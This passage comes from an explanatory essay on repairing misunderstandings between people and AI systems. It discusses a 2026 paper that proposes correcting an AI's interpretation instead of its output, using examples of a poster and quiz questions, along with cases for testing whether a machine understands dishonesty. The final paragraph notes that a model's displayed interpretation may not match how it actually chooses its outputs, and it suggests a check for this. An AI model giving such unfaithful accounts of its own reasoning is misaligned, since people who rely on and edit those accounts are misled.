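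Another reader pointed out that an ambush in war is deceptive but seems different from luring enemies in with a white flag, because both sides want surrender to remain possible. Cases like these would be worth adding to a test, since a machine that had learned only "dishonesty means causing false beliefs" would wrongly classify the ant trap and the ambush as dishonest.

### Repairing a misunderstanding

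Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer argue in *Alignment Games* (2026) that when a check fails, it is often better to correct the AI's interpretation of the request than to correct the output. In their example, someone asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old", wanting less text and bolder shapes. The AI adds bright colors and cartoons instead. If the person now asks for something less childish, the AI may change the colors, which were fine, and leave all the text.

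The paper divides an interpretation into parts, such as which features matter, what they should be like and which take priority. Two collaborators may differ in only one of these, so they should find out which before they change anything. To resolve the difference, the person can add a fact, for instance that children will see the poster from across a school hallway. The person can also suggest a comparison, such as a children's museum instead of a birthday party, or change the interpretation directly by saying that readability matters more than originality.

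Subramonyam and colleagues accept differences between the two interpretations as long as they do not affect the task. A small disagreement about a safety requirement can matter more than a large one about what "playful" brings to mind. This standard is sensible for a poster, where the person can see the result and object. It is harder to apply to a machine that acts on its own, because differences that do not affect the current task may affect later ones.

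The paper also proposes that an AI should show its interpretation so that people can edit it. In one example, a teacher has an AI write quiz questions from a textbook, but the questions miss what is important. The AI could show that it had judged importance by how often a term appears, and the teacher could delete that criterion and tell it to favor explanations of causes. The example is hypothetical, though based on problems that users of an earlier system reported, and the researchers have not tested whether such repairs work.

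They also caution that the displayed interpretation does not faithfully describe what happens inside the model. A model could show a good account of "important" but choose questions in some other way. The teacher can check this by giving the displayed account to a fresh copy of the model and comparing the questions it writes with the original ones, much as researchers test a model's description of a new word. If the two sets differ noticeably, editing the account may not change what the model does.
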